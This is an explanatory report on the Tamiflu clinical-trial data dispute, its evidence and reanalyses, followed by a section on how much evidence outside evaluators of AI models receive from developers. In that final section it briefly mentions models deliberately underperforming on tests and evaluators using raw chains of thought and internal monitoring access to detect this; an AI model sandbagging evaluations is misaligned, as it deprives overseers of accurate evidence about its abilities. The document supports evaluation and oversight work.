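# The Tamiflu trial-data dispute and independent access to AI evaluation evidence

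## What was the Tamiflu dispute about, and how did the reviewers get the full reports?

The Tamiflu dispute was about access to unpublished records of clinical trials of oseltamivir, an influenza drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. It began in 2009, when researchers who review medical evidence for the Cochrane Collaboration asked for the data behind a claim that the drug prevents complications such as pneumonia. They included the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson and Peter Doshi, then a doctoral student. Roche delivered the full trial reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal BMJ. A similar question about access now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers publish summaries of their own safety tests and outside evaluators see varying amounts of the underlying records.

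### The drug and the layers of trial evidence

Oseltamivir (Tamiflu) is a neuraminidase inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme that influenza viruses use to spread from infected cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999, and the European Union licensed it in 2002. Patients swallow it as a capsule but have to inhale zanamivir (Relenza), the competing drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), so oseltamivir was the obvious choice for a pandemic. There was broad agreement that it shortens influenza symptoms a little. The dispute was about whether it also prevents pneumonia, hospital admissions and deaths, which matter most to a government preparing for a pandemic.

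A Cochrane review gathers all the trials relevant to a medical question, judges how reliable they are, and pools their results in a meta-analysis if the trials are similar enough. Reviewers had mostly worked from journal articles. *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues, 2011) cited a survey in which fewer than 10% of Cochrane reviews included unpublished data.

The journal article on a trial is a summary of a few pages that gives the main totals. The clinical study report is the sponsor's full account of the trial, written for drug regulators and often thousands of pages long. It contains the protocol and its amendments, the analysis plan, the case histories of patients who suffered adverse events, and a blank copy of the case report form, on which trial staff record what happened to each participant. The most detailed evidence is the individual participant data,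 the records of each person from which the sponsor computes every total in the report.

When an article reports that a drug halves the rate of pneumonia, it gives the number of cases in each group. The blank form in the study report shows how staff were supposed to confirm a case, for example whether they needed a chest X-ray or could just tick a box. With the participant data, an outsider can recount the cases or apply a stricter definition.

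### The 2003 meta-analysis and the stockpiles

The claim about complications came from a meta-analysis that Laurent Kaiser and colleagues published in 2003 with Roche's funding. They pooled ten trials that Roche had sponsored in the late 1990s. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 4.6% of those on oseltamivir developed a lower respiratory infection that led to antibiotics, against 10.3% on placebo. The rates of hospital admission were 0.7% and 1.7%. Both rates were more than halved with oseltamivir, but doctors would have to treat about 18 patients to prevent one such infection and about 100 to prevent one admission.

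Only two of the ten trials had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so readers had to take the pooled figures for the other eight on trust, and many institutions did. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) traced most, perhaps all, of the official statements that Tamiflu reduces complications or hospital admissions to this one paper. They found such statements from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Australian regulator and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The Cochrane reviewers had also relied on the paper in their 2006 update.

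Governments bought Tamiflu in bulk, at first because they feared avian influenza. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the H1N1 ("swine flu") outbreak of 2009. According to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), England's Department of Health spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu from 2006-07 to 2012-13, and another £136 million on Relenza.

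The auditors also reconstructed how the department had justified the purchase. A Cabinet Office review had found no published evidence that antivirals reduce deaths, and very limited evidence that they reduce complications or hospital admissions. The government's scientific advisers still recommended that planners assume antivirals would cut both admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%. They inferred that figure from published evidence on complications and unpublished evidence on deaths. The department's 2008 business case used the resulting model, which showed a net benefit of around £32 billion a year in the worst case.

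The National Audit Office concluded that a stockpile was likely to be justified even on more cautious assumptions about the drug, because a severe pandemic would cost so much. But it criticised the loss of £74 million worth of Tamiflu, which the department wrote off because the health service had kept poor records of how it was stored.

### From a reader's comment to the full reports

During the 2009 outbreak, the British and Australian governments commissioned an update of the Cochrane review. While the reviewers were preparing it, Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, sent them a comment pointing out that their conclusion on complications depended on the Kaiser paper alone, and that eight of the paper's ten trials were unpublished.

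The reviewers asked Kaiser and the two published trials' lead authors for the original data. Heneghan and Jefferson (2023) recall in *The Story of Influenza Antivirals* that none of them had the dataset by 2009 and that all referred the reviewers to Roche. Roche later maintained that authors in those years had full access to the data, even when professional medical writers had helped draft their papers. Both accounts may be true, since an author can see data during a study without keeping a copy.

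On 8 October 2009 Roche declined the reviewers' request, saying that another group was starting a similar meta-analysis. That autumn it also offered them a confidentiality agreement, which they refused to sign. The agreement would have required them to keep everything Roche disclosed confidential and not to reveal "the existence and terms of this Agreement". A Cochrane review has to show readers what evidence it used and where it came from. Under the agreement, the reviewers could not have done this or explained why not. They left the eight unpublished trials out of the update and concluded that Tamiflu's effect on complications was unknown.

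The BMJ published that update in December 2009, along with the results of its joint investigation with Channel 4 News. Roche replied in the journal on 8 December that it was "very happy to have its data reviewed by appropriate authorities or ...". It pledged to put "full study reports" of the ten trials on a password-protected site "within the coming days".

The reviewers received around 3,200 pages and did not realise at first that the reports were incomplete. They then saw from the tables of contents that each report seemed to have four or five modules, and that Roche had sent only the first. Jefferson and colleagues described the delivery as module 1 of seven reports, while Doshi and colleagues later wrote of sections from all ten. Module 1 lacked the protocol, the analysis plan and the detailed case histories. Roche later said that a full report of a late-stage trial is typically 2,000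 to 3,000 pages long, so ten of them might fill 20,000 pages or more.

Even the partial reports changed how the reviewers worked. The reports listed ten serious adverse events in the two published trials, three of them classed as possibly related to oseltamivir. One of the journal articles had not mentioned serious adverse events, and the other had stated that none were drug-related. Roche replied, in a response printed on the BMJ's blog by Cohen (2012) in *Roche responds*, that the three events concerned two patients. One was pregnant, and the company routinely records pregnancies. The other had a bowel infection that the treating doctor attributed definitely to an antibiotic and possibly to oseltamivir. This is a fair reply on the drug's safety, but readers of the articles could not have known that any serious adverse events had been classed as possibly related to the drug.

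The reviewers also began compiling their own list of trials and found gaps in Roche's. The company's list of 101 sponsored and supported studies omitted a large trial by its Shanghai office. The largest treatment trial, M76001, had been published only as a conference abstract. The reviewers decided to base their next review on clinical study reports from the whole trial programme instead of journal articles.

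Roche was unwilling to send more, so the reviewers turned to the regulators. In 2011 the EMA released tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom of information request. The reviewers based their January 2012 update on these files and on documents from the FDA and the Japanese authorities. But the EMA did not hold full reports for at least 15 of the trials, so the reviewers still needed to get those from Roche.

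The BMJ had meanwhile posted the correspondence online as part of its campaign. In November 2012 Roche proposed "a multi-party advisory board" to review all the Tamiflu data. The reviewers declined, according to *Release all Tamiflu data as promised, argue researchers* (2012), a BMJ press release published by Medical Xpress. They replied that there was nothing to debate until Roche kept its 2009 promise, and that their methods had been public for nearly two years without any specific objection from the company.

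Roche was also under growing pressure from elsewhere. In January 2013 the BMJ, Cochrane and others launched AllTrials, a campaign for the registration and reporting of every clinical trial, and GSK agreed to release 30 study reports on Relenza. On 2 April 2013 a Roche manager, Donald MacLean, emailed the reviewers offering reports on "all 74 Roche sponsored trials" (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). Roche would send the reports in stages over several months, after editing them to protect patients' confidentiality and its own legitimate commercial interests. The reviewers welcomed the offer cautiously because they had heard such a promise before.

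Roche had delivered the full reports by September 2013, according to Torjesen in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*. The April 2014 review covered 46 trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) and zanamivir, with more than 24,000 participants and over 160,000 pages of documents. It found no good evidence that oseltamivir reduces admissions or serious complications. Roche rejected that conclusion.

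### Roche's reasons and the reviewers' replies

Doshi and colleagues published Roche's reasons for withholding the reports, along with their own replies. Apart from the refused contract, the main reasons were these.

| Date | Roche's reason | The reviewers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another expert group already had access to the study reports, and a second analysis might conflict with its work. | One group's access is no reason to refuse another. |
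| August 2010 | Roche had already supplied some 3,200 pages, more than outsiders normally get without a confidentiality agreement. | Roche had promised full reports, and this was a fraction of them. |
| August 2010 | Patient confidentiality, data exclusivity and intellectual property set limits on release. | Protocols and analysis plans hardly raise these problems, and Roche could anonymise personal data. |
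| August 2010 | Some of the reviewers lacked independence, and they were copying journalists into emails. | Roche never gave the specifics they asked for, and the press has a legitimate interest in a global public health drug. |
| January and February 2011 | The other trials were available in journals or as summaries on Roche's website, or had been halted early, or were still running. | Articles and short summaries cannot replace the study reports. |
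| April 2011 | The reviewers had all the detail they needed, and weighing benefits against risks was the regulators' job. | Reviewers decide what their review requires, and independent researchers share the task of assessing drugs. |
| January 2012 | Roche had made full data available to health authorities around the world. | Making data available is different from providing them: the EMA had not asked for many of the full reports. |

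One party to the dispute compiled this record and chose the quotations, but Roche's written answers to the BMJ in January 2012 confirm the two positions Roche held at the end. It repeated that the 3,200 pages were "very detailed information" and that assessing benefit and risk was the role of health authorities. Roche was willing to share quite detailed evidence with outside researchers who accepted its conditions. Under a signed agreement, it gave two Harvard epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch and Miguel Hernán, electronic datasets from the ten trials and then access to the protocols and study reports.

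The reviewers agreed that legality, feasibility and the confidentiality of patients and doctors were valid concerns, though Roche never explained how these applied to the documents in question. They called Roche's request for a full analysis plan reasonable, and on 11 December 2010 they sent the company their peer-reviewed protocol. They also took seriously the worry that a hostile analyst could search a large dataset for damaging results, and proposed that researchers register their plans in advance so that anyone could see which analyses they had planned. The reviewers had found no commercially sensitive information in the lightly redacted reports from the EMA. That is some evidence against the trade-secrets objection, although the EMA had made its redactions before the reviewers saw the files.

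### What the regulators had, and what they concluded

Regulators disagreed about whether Tamiflu reduced complications, which weakened Roche's argument that they had already evaluated the drug. The FDA receives full study reports and, as the National Audit Office noted, asks companies for patient-level data so that it can run its own analyses. It found that Tamiflu modestly shortened illness, but concluded that Roche had not shown a reduction in complications. It required Roche to state this on the label, and in April 2000 it cited the company for claiming otherwise. European regulators do not ask for patient-level data when a company applies for a licence, and would need more analysts to use them. The EMA, with only part of the study reports, accepted the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications.

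Roche's account, which Cohen printed, suggests that the FDA reached a more cautious conclusion at least partly because of how it examined the evidence, not just how much it had. Roche wrote that both agencies had received the reports of the ten Kaiser trials. According to Roche, the FDA would not accept a doctor's clinical diagnosis of pneumonia, bronchitis or sinusitis without confirmation such as a chest X-ray, which the trials had not collected. Other agencies accepted the clinical diagnoses. Full reports make this kind of examination possible because they show how the investigators diagnosed each complication, but reviewers still have to decide whether to accept an unconfirmed diagnosis.

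The FDA's scrutiny also had limits. M76001 was still recruiting patients when Roche closed the database for its original application, and Cohen wrote that the FDA never independently analysed this trial, the largest of the treatment trials. The FDA's conclusion also had little influence elsewhere in the US government. The CDC's advisers and the health department kept stating that the drug reduces complications, and the FDA did not publicly correct them. Lack of access is a poor explanation for this, because the drug's label was public.

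### The rules since 2014

The reviewers posted Roche's study reports online with their 2014 review so that anyone could check their work. That year the EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit for its assessments. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the published package includes the protocol, the statistical methods and the blank case report form, but companies first redact personal data and any information the agency accepts as commercially confidential. The package does not include individual participant data.

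EMA published the first reports in October 2016. It suspended publication at the end of 2018 because of its move to Amsterdam, and the pandemic prolonged the suspension for everything except COVID-19 products. Publication resumed in 2023 with new active substances. According to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025), the policy has covered all new marketing applications and major extensions of use since May 2025, except for generics, hybrids and biosimilars. EMA published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures in 2025, by its count in *Key figures in 2025*.

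The policy does not cover applications from before 2015, so it would not have released the original Tamiflu files. Europe has a separate law on reporting trial results, but *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an academic study which found that half of Europe's medicine trials broke it. In July 2026, the EMA announced measures to improve reporting.

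## What did the full reports show, and did they settle whether the drug works?

The full reports confirmed that Tamiflu shortens influenza symptoms a little and gave new reasons to doubt that it prevents pneumonia. They did not settle whether it keeps people out of hospital. Few patients in the trials became seriously ill, and the reports contained no test results confirming the pneumonia cases staff had recorded.

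### The 2014 review and its results

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the results in the BMJ in April 2014, in *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children*. They had obtained clinical study reports for 83 trials from Roche and the EMA, and looked for randomised, placebo-controlled trials in people who had caught influenza naturally or might have been exposed to it. They screened 23 such trials for completeness and consistency, and analysed 20. They did not use journal articles, even for trials that had been published in one.

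The main analysis was by intention to treat, which means it counted all randomised participants in their assigned groups, whether or not a test later confirmed influenza. In the table, a risk ratio is the rate in the oseltamivir group divided by the rate in the placebo group, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

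| Outcome | Effect of oseltamivir | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first relief of symptoms, adults | 16.8 hours shorter | 8.4 to 25.1 hours |
| Time to first relief of symptoms, children without asthma | 29 hours shorter | 12 to 47 hours |
| Hospital admission, adults | Risk ratio 0.92 | 0.57 to 1.50 |
| Recorded pneumonia, adults | Risk ratio 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.90 |
| Symptomatic influenza, prevention trials | 3.1 percentage points fewer people | 1.8 to 3.9 points |
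| Nausea, adults treated for influenza | 3.7 points more people | 0.9 to 7.4 points |
| Vomiting, adults treated for influenza | 4.6 points more people | 2.4 to 7.6 points |
| Psychiatric events, prevention trials | 1.1 points more people | 0.1 to 2.8 points |

The confidence interval for the drug's effect on hospital admissions runs from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. The trials therefore did not show that the drug reduces admissions, but they did not rule out a worthwhile reduction. A volunteer statistician made this point in the Science Media Centre's *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza* (2014), but judged the review's main claims "broadly justified".

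The same appraisal found the evidence on some harms weak. The increase in psychiatric events in the prevention trials was statistically significant only when the reviewers included events from when participants were off the drug. An increase in kidney problems was not quite significant. The reviewers' press release mentioned the extra nausea and vomiting but left out a reduction in diarrhoea among adults.

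### How the blank forms changed the pneumonia result

The pneumonia figure seems at first to support Roche. About 2.2% of adults on placebo had a recorded pneumonia. The risk ratio of 0.55 implies a rate of about 1.2% on oseltamivir, a difference of one percentage point. Doctors would have to treat about 100 people to avoid one recorded case.

The reviewers then used the blank case report forms to see how each trial had recorded pneumonia. The risk ratio for pneumonia was 0.50 in trials with a non-specific form and 0.93 in trials with a form specific to the diagnosis (P=0.025). The apparent benefit nearly disappeared where the form required more detail. One possible explanation is that staff using a vague form sometimes recorded a bad cough as pneumonia. A drug that eases symptoms would then reduce the number of recorded cases without preventing any lung infections.

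A journal article could not have revealed this, because its totals count cases the same way whether they came from a vague form or a detailed one. The Kaiser meta-analysis also pooled its ten trials, so a reader who suspected the problem could not have separated them by type of form. Even the participant data might not have been enough without the forms, because a dataset can list a diagnosis but omit the question that staff had to answer.

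The result is still uncertain, because there were only 66 cases of pneumonia, and dividing them by type of form and treatment leaves small numbers in each group. A few different diagnoses could have changed the risk ratios considerably. Nobody assigned the forms to trials at random, so the two sets of trials may also have differed in other ways, such as the patients they recruited or the severity of the influenza season. The forms are a good reason to distrust the pooled figure of 0.55, but they do not show that the true effect is zero.

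### Comparing summaries with fuller reports

The reviewers made two other comparisons between a summary and a more detailed account of the same trials. The first used the partial reports of 2009 and found the serious adverse events missing from the two published articles. In response, Jefferson and colleagues argued that journals should require the detailed report along with the manuscript, so that peer reviewers could check one against the other. Two articles are too few to show how often such omissions occur, but they show that if an article mentions no serious events, readers cannot take that as evidence that none occurred.

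The other comparison, *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), was more systematic. The researchers assessed 14 trials twice, first using the core reports, which describe a trial's methods and results, and later using the full reports with all the appendices. Both times they applied Cochrane's standard checklist, which covers, for example, whether the randomisation was sound, whether patients and staff could tell who was getting the drug, and whether results were missing. For each item, the assessor rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

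Using the core reports, the team had given 62 "low" ratings, 42 "unclear" and 26 "high". After reading the full reports, it changed 34 of the "low" ratings and 28 of the "unclear" ones to "high". It changed no rating from "high" to "low".

These figures overstate how many faults the team discovered. Because full reports have no page limit, the team saw no excuse for missing details, so it dropped the "unclear" rating for full reports and counted missing information as "high" risk. A peer reviewer asked what would happen if the team kept "unclear". In that case, only 12 of the 62 "low" ratings became "high", and 22 became "unclear". The total number of "high" ratings was then 24, slightly fewer than with the core reports, while "unclear" ratings rose from 42 to 64. Under this more conventional rule, reading the full reports mainly made the team less certain that the trials were sound.

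Some of the reasons for that uncertainty were quite specific:

- Only one of the 14 trials had a protocol in its report that predated the enrolment of patients, and only two had an analysis plan that clearly did. This does not prove that Roche planned its analyses after seeing the results, since a report may contain only a later version of the plan. But it prevented the reviewers from checking.
- In one group of trials, the case histories and the table of hospital admissions disagreed. One placebo patient went to hospital according to the case history but was missing from the table, and for another patient it was the other way round.
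- In a separate trial, the certificate describing the capsules showed that the drug and the placebo had slightly different colours, ivory and light yellow. The core report and the journal article had mentioned only a placebo or a "matching placebo".

The study is limited as evidence about journal articles because the team could not compare them with the full reports. Roche had published too few of the trials, and the earlier assessments had used an outdated checklist. The team was also campaigning for access when it made its judgements, which it described as highly subjective. The documented discrepancies are therefore stronger evidence than the count of changed ratings.

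### Objections to the 2014 review

Roche rejected the review within a day. Its US subsidiary, Genentech, complained in *Response to Cochrane's Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* (2014) that the reviewers had included only 20 of 77 available trials. This objection is weak because Roche's programme included studies that could not have answered the question, such as one that measured heart rhythms in healthy volunteers. Genentech was more justified in pointing out that the reviewers had not used the patient-level data available to them, which would have let them examine particular groups of patients.

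Roche's British press release, *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014), called the reviewers' methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and said the reviewers were inexperienced with such data, as they had already said themselves. The Science Media Centre's statistician considered their methods appropriate but thought only wider use would show whether the new approach had missed anything.

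Several influenza researchers objected more to the publicity than to the analysis. Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire* (2014) reported that a dozen experts saw no substantial new findings in the study reports. The press release had rounded the 17-hour reduction in adults down to "just half a day" and omitted the 29-hour reduction in children. Carl Heneghan, one of the reviewers, called the stockpiles "money thrown down the drain". Peter Horby, an influenza researcher at Oxford, praised the review as thorough and pointed out that it never called the drugs useless, although some newspapers had reported that it did.

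The critics also said that the trials were too small to measure effects on hospital admissions and complications. The BMJ and Cochrane agreed that this made firm conclusions difficult, but replied that earlier analyses had used trials of the drug to claim a benefit and that their own review challenged that claim. This reasonably answers those analyses, though it does not justify saying that the drug has no effect on admissions.

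### The 2015 reanalysis of individual participant data

*Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, Lancet, 2015) was the most substantial challenge. It pooled the individual records of 4,328 adults from nine Roche trials. Roche paid for the work through an unrestricted grant to the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science, a foundation. According to the paper's acknowledgments, neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis or the decision to publish, although Roche supplied the data and answered questions about them.

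Dobson and colleagues reported their main results for patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza:

- Symptoms cleared up after a median of 97.5 hours on oseltamivir and 122.7 hours on placebo, a difference of about 25 hours. Among everyone randomised, the difference was about 18 hours, close to the 2014 result.
- Lower respiratory complications that led to antibiotics occurred in 4.9% of patients on oseltamivir and 8.7% on placebo (risk ratio 0.56, 0.42 to 0.75).
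- Hospital admissions occurred in 0.6% and 1.7% (risk ratio 0.37, 0.17 to 0.81).
- Nausea and vomiting were more common with the drug, but the analysis found no effect on psychiatric disorders or serious adverse events.

The hospital admission result depended on which patients the analysis counted. Among all randomised patients, it was not quite statistically significant (p=0.066), as statisticians noted in the Science Media Centre's *meta-analysis investigating effectiveness and side-effects of Tamiflu* (2015). They also advised caution because the reasons for admission showed no pattern.

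There is a good case for counting only patients with confirmed influenza, because the drug acts on influenza viruses and including people with other infections dilutes any effect. For this reason, a response in the BMJ to *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir* called the results for everyone randomised misleading.

The Cochrane reviewers replied that doctors often prescribe the drug without a test, so they need to know how well it works in everyone who appears to have influenza. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new meta-analysis* (2015), Heneghan gave an example in which 30% of these patients have influenza. Even if Dobson's result is correct, treating 1,000 such patients would then prevent about three hospital admissions.

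The statistical reply was that the patients classified as infected were not balanced between the two groups. Some trials identified infection partly by a rise in antibodies, and the reviewers suspected that oseltamivir reduces the antibody response. If so, the test would miss some infected patients in the oseltamivir group, and randomisation would no longer protect the comparison. Counting everyone randomised avoids this problem but dilutes the measured effect. Both analyses are informative, but one estimates the drug's effect in people with influenza and the other its effect in everyone enrolled.

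The evidence on complications was again hard to interpret. Kubo and colleagues noted in a letter to the Lancet that 143 of the 178 lower respiratory complications in Dobson's analysis were bronchitis, 30 were pneumonia and five were other conditions. Bronchitis usually needs no antibiotics, so an antibiotic prescription is weak evidence that a case was serious. Dobson and colleagues also counted only complications that arose more than 48 hours after randomisation. The Kaiser paper had made the same exclusion because its authors thought the drug could not have worked by then. Heneghan objected that an intention-to-treat analysis should count every event after randomisation.

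Jefferson said that the two teams reached different conclusions through a "differing interpretation of the same data". This is largely true, because whom to count, when to start counting and whether to accept a doctor's unconfirmed diagnosis are questions of method. Releasing more documents lets readers see these choices, but doesn't establish which are right.

The dispute over hospital admissions was about the data. In another of the Lancet letters, Radecki compared five trials included in both analyses and found substantially different figures for admissions. The Cochrane team had already found that the case histories and tables in some reports did not match. An auditor with both the full study reports and the participant data could investigate such differences patient by patient, but Dobson and colleagues did not list the reports among their sources, and the Cochrane review did not analyse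 the participant data.

### Patients in hospital and the use of observational studies

For public health agencies, the main question was how far the trials applied to severe influenza. The CDC (2014) left its recommendations unchanged, saying it considered observational studies of hospital patients as well as randomised trials in outpatients. The Infectious Diseases Society of America objected that the trials mostly enrolled healthy outpatients with mild illness, according to Healio's *Controversy surrounds recent papers on use of neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* (2014).

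The best-known observational study, by Muthuri and colleagues, covered about 30,000 patients admitted to hospital during the 2009–10 pandemic. It found that treatment with neuraminidase inhibitors reduced deaths by 25%. Roche helped to fund it. Doctors decide who gets the drug in such a study, so the treated and untreated patients may differ from the start. A patient who dies soon after admission may also never have the chance to start treatment, and then counts as an untreated death, which can make the drug look more effective than it is. Members of the Cochrane team and other statisticians criticised the study's methods.

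In the Lancet, Nguyen-Van-Tam, Openshaw and Nicholson (2014) defended the use of observational evidence. They argued that trials in mostly healthy people with mild illness could not be expected to show an effect on severe disease, though they did not dismiss the Cochrane findings. In their reply (2014), the Cochrane reviewers acknowledged that their review had covered typical patients with influenza-like illness, not the hospital patients in the observational studies. They still considered randomised trials more reliable for establishing whether a treatment works.

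The two sides disagreed over how much to trust observational studies, which they had to rely on because suitable trials did not exist. The overview *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) found no randomised trials that it could pool on severe outcomes. It described the gap between the drug's modest benefit in healthy people and its large apparent effect on deaths as unexplained, but still recommended it for hospital patients with confirmed influenza.

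### Later trials and WHO guidance

In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) moved oseltamivir from the core section of its list of essential medicines to the complementary section. *Oseltamivir plus usual care versus usual care for influenza-like illness in primary care*, published by Butler and colleagues in 2020, reported a trial of 3,266 patients in 15 European countries. Patients given oseltamivir recovered about one day sooner than those given usual care alone, and older, sicker patients recovered two to three days sooner. Because the trial used no placebo, patients knew what they were taking, which may have affected when they reported feeling better. But the earlier trials also found that the drug shortens illness.

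Trials of severe influenza remained scarce. *Comparison of Antiviral Agents for Seasonal Influenza Outcomes in Healthy Adults and Children* (2021) identified 33 completed antiviral trials, of which 29 recruited outpatients and only four included hospital patients.

*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 randomised trials with 6,295 patients and counted only those with confirmed influenza, as the drug's defenders had recommended. The risk ratio for hospital admission was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.27. This weakens Dobson's finding considerably, since a larger set of trials showed no clear benefit even in the patients most likely to respond. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), a still larger analysis, found that oseltamivir has little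 or no effect on admissions even among patients at high risk.

The WHO commissioned a separate review for severe influenza, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024 as *Antivirals for treatment of severe influenza*. They found eight trials with 1,424 participants. Oseltamivir may have shortened hospital stays by about a day and a half, but the evidence on deaths was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The WHO's 2024 guidelines advise against oseltamivir for non-severe influenza and conditionally recommend it for severe cases.

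## What evidence do outside evaluators of AI systems receive today?

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. A few now work inside the largest AI companies and read records the public never sees. The companies decide which records to show them and can usually keep sensitive details out of the published results. Everyone else depends on what developers and evaluators publish, which often omits the information needed to judge a test.

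### The layers of evidence

Suppose a developer announces that its new model answered 70% of the questions on a test of virology knowledge. An outsider who has only that score can do little more than compare it with other models' scores. The system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, usually adds a short description of the test and the developer's interpretation of the result. Beyond the system card, there are several more detailed levels of evidence.

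| Layer | What it contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | The average result on a test | How the model compares with others tested under the same conditions |
| System card | Summaries of the developer's own tests and those of invited outsiders | Which risks the developer tested for, and whether its conclusions fit the results it reports |
| Full methods | The tasks, prompts, scoring rules, and the tools and time the model had | Whether the test measures the right ability, and whether another team could repeat it |
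| Item-level data | The model's response and score on each question | Whether the average is correct, and whether faulty questions distort it |
| Evaluation transcripts | The complete record of each test run: prompts, outputs, tool use and, where available, the model's written reasoning | Why the model succeeded or failed |
| Access to the model | The ability to run new tests, sometimes on unreleased versions | Whether the result holds up under other tests |

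In the virology example, item-level data might reveal that some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. Transcripts might show that the model looked up the answers online, or that it failed because a software tool crashed.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, so some evaluators want its raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reported that several organisations had received this text, and that it helped them identify deliberate underperformance that might not have been visible elsewhere.

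Evaluators who can test a model themselves still need the developer's records, because new tests may not show how the developer obtained its own result, and some tests are too expensive to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to do the same. OpenAI gave reviewers records of the test runs and details of the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

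Some safety claims are about the company more than the model. One example, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses a model internally. To check this, an evaluator needs to read internal documents and talk to staff. According to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not see what had happened during training or while the company was using the model internally.

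### What published reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 published evaluation reports for the background a reader needs to interpret them. Only seven stated what resources the evaluators had, and only three disclosed how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. If a report finds no dangerous behaviour but doesn't describe the evaluators' resources, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators searched thoroughly or had only a few days and limited access.

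Developers' own reports have similar gaps. The STREAM reporting standard (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests of their models, including how they scored the answers, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how well people did on the same test. A reader needs these details to judge whether a low score means the model is safe.

Outsiders cannot count on AI companies to volunteer details, as the low average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index shows. The index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The fall overstates how much individual companies changed, because the index had added new companies and revised its criteria. The index also covers many subjects besides safety testing, such as training data and how people use the models.

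### Access under contract before October 2026

Evaluators who see more than the published reports do so under terms they agree with the developer. In November 2025, OpenAI described its terms and published excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI said it used to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. The Cochrane reviewers had refused a similar secrecy clause from Roche in 2009, although OpenAI did make some of its terms public. OpenAI offered to pay its evaluators regardless of their findings, and some declined payment.

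The evidence could vary a great deal even between reviews of one company by one evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models:

- In 2025, METR received an unredacted risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from earlier tests of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
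- For a report from February 2026, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.
- For the section on misalignment in the August 2026 report, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

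An internal report is still the developer's account of its evidence. Reviewers who have only the report can find weak arguments in it, but they cannot check whether its figures match the test records.

METR obtained broader access for a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.

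The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the project before approving any information for the report, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these terms and made it less willing to contest redactions.

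### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

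Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to examine that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish.

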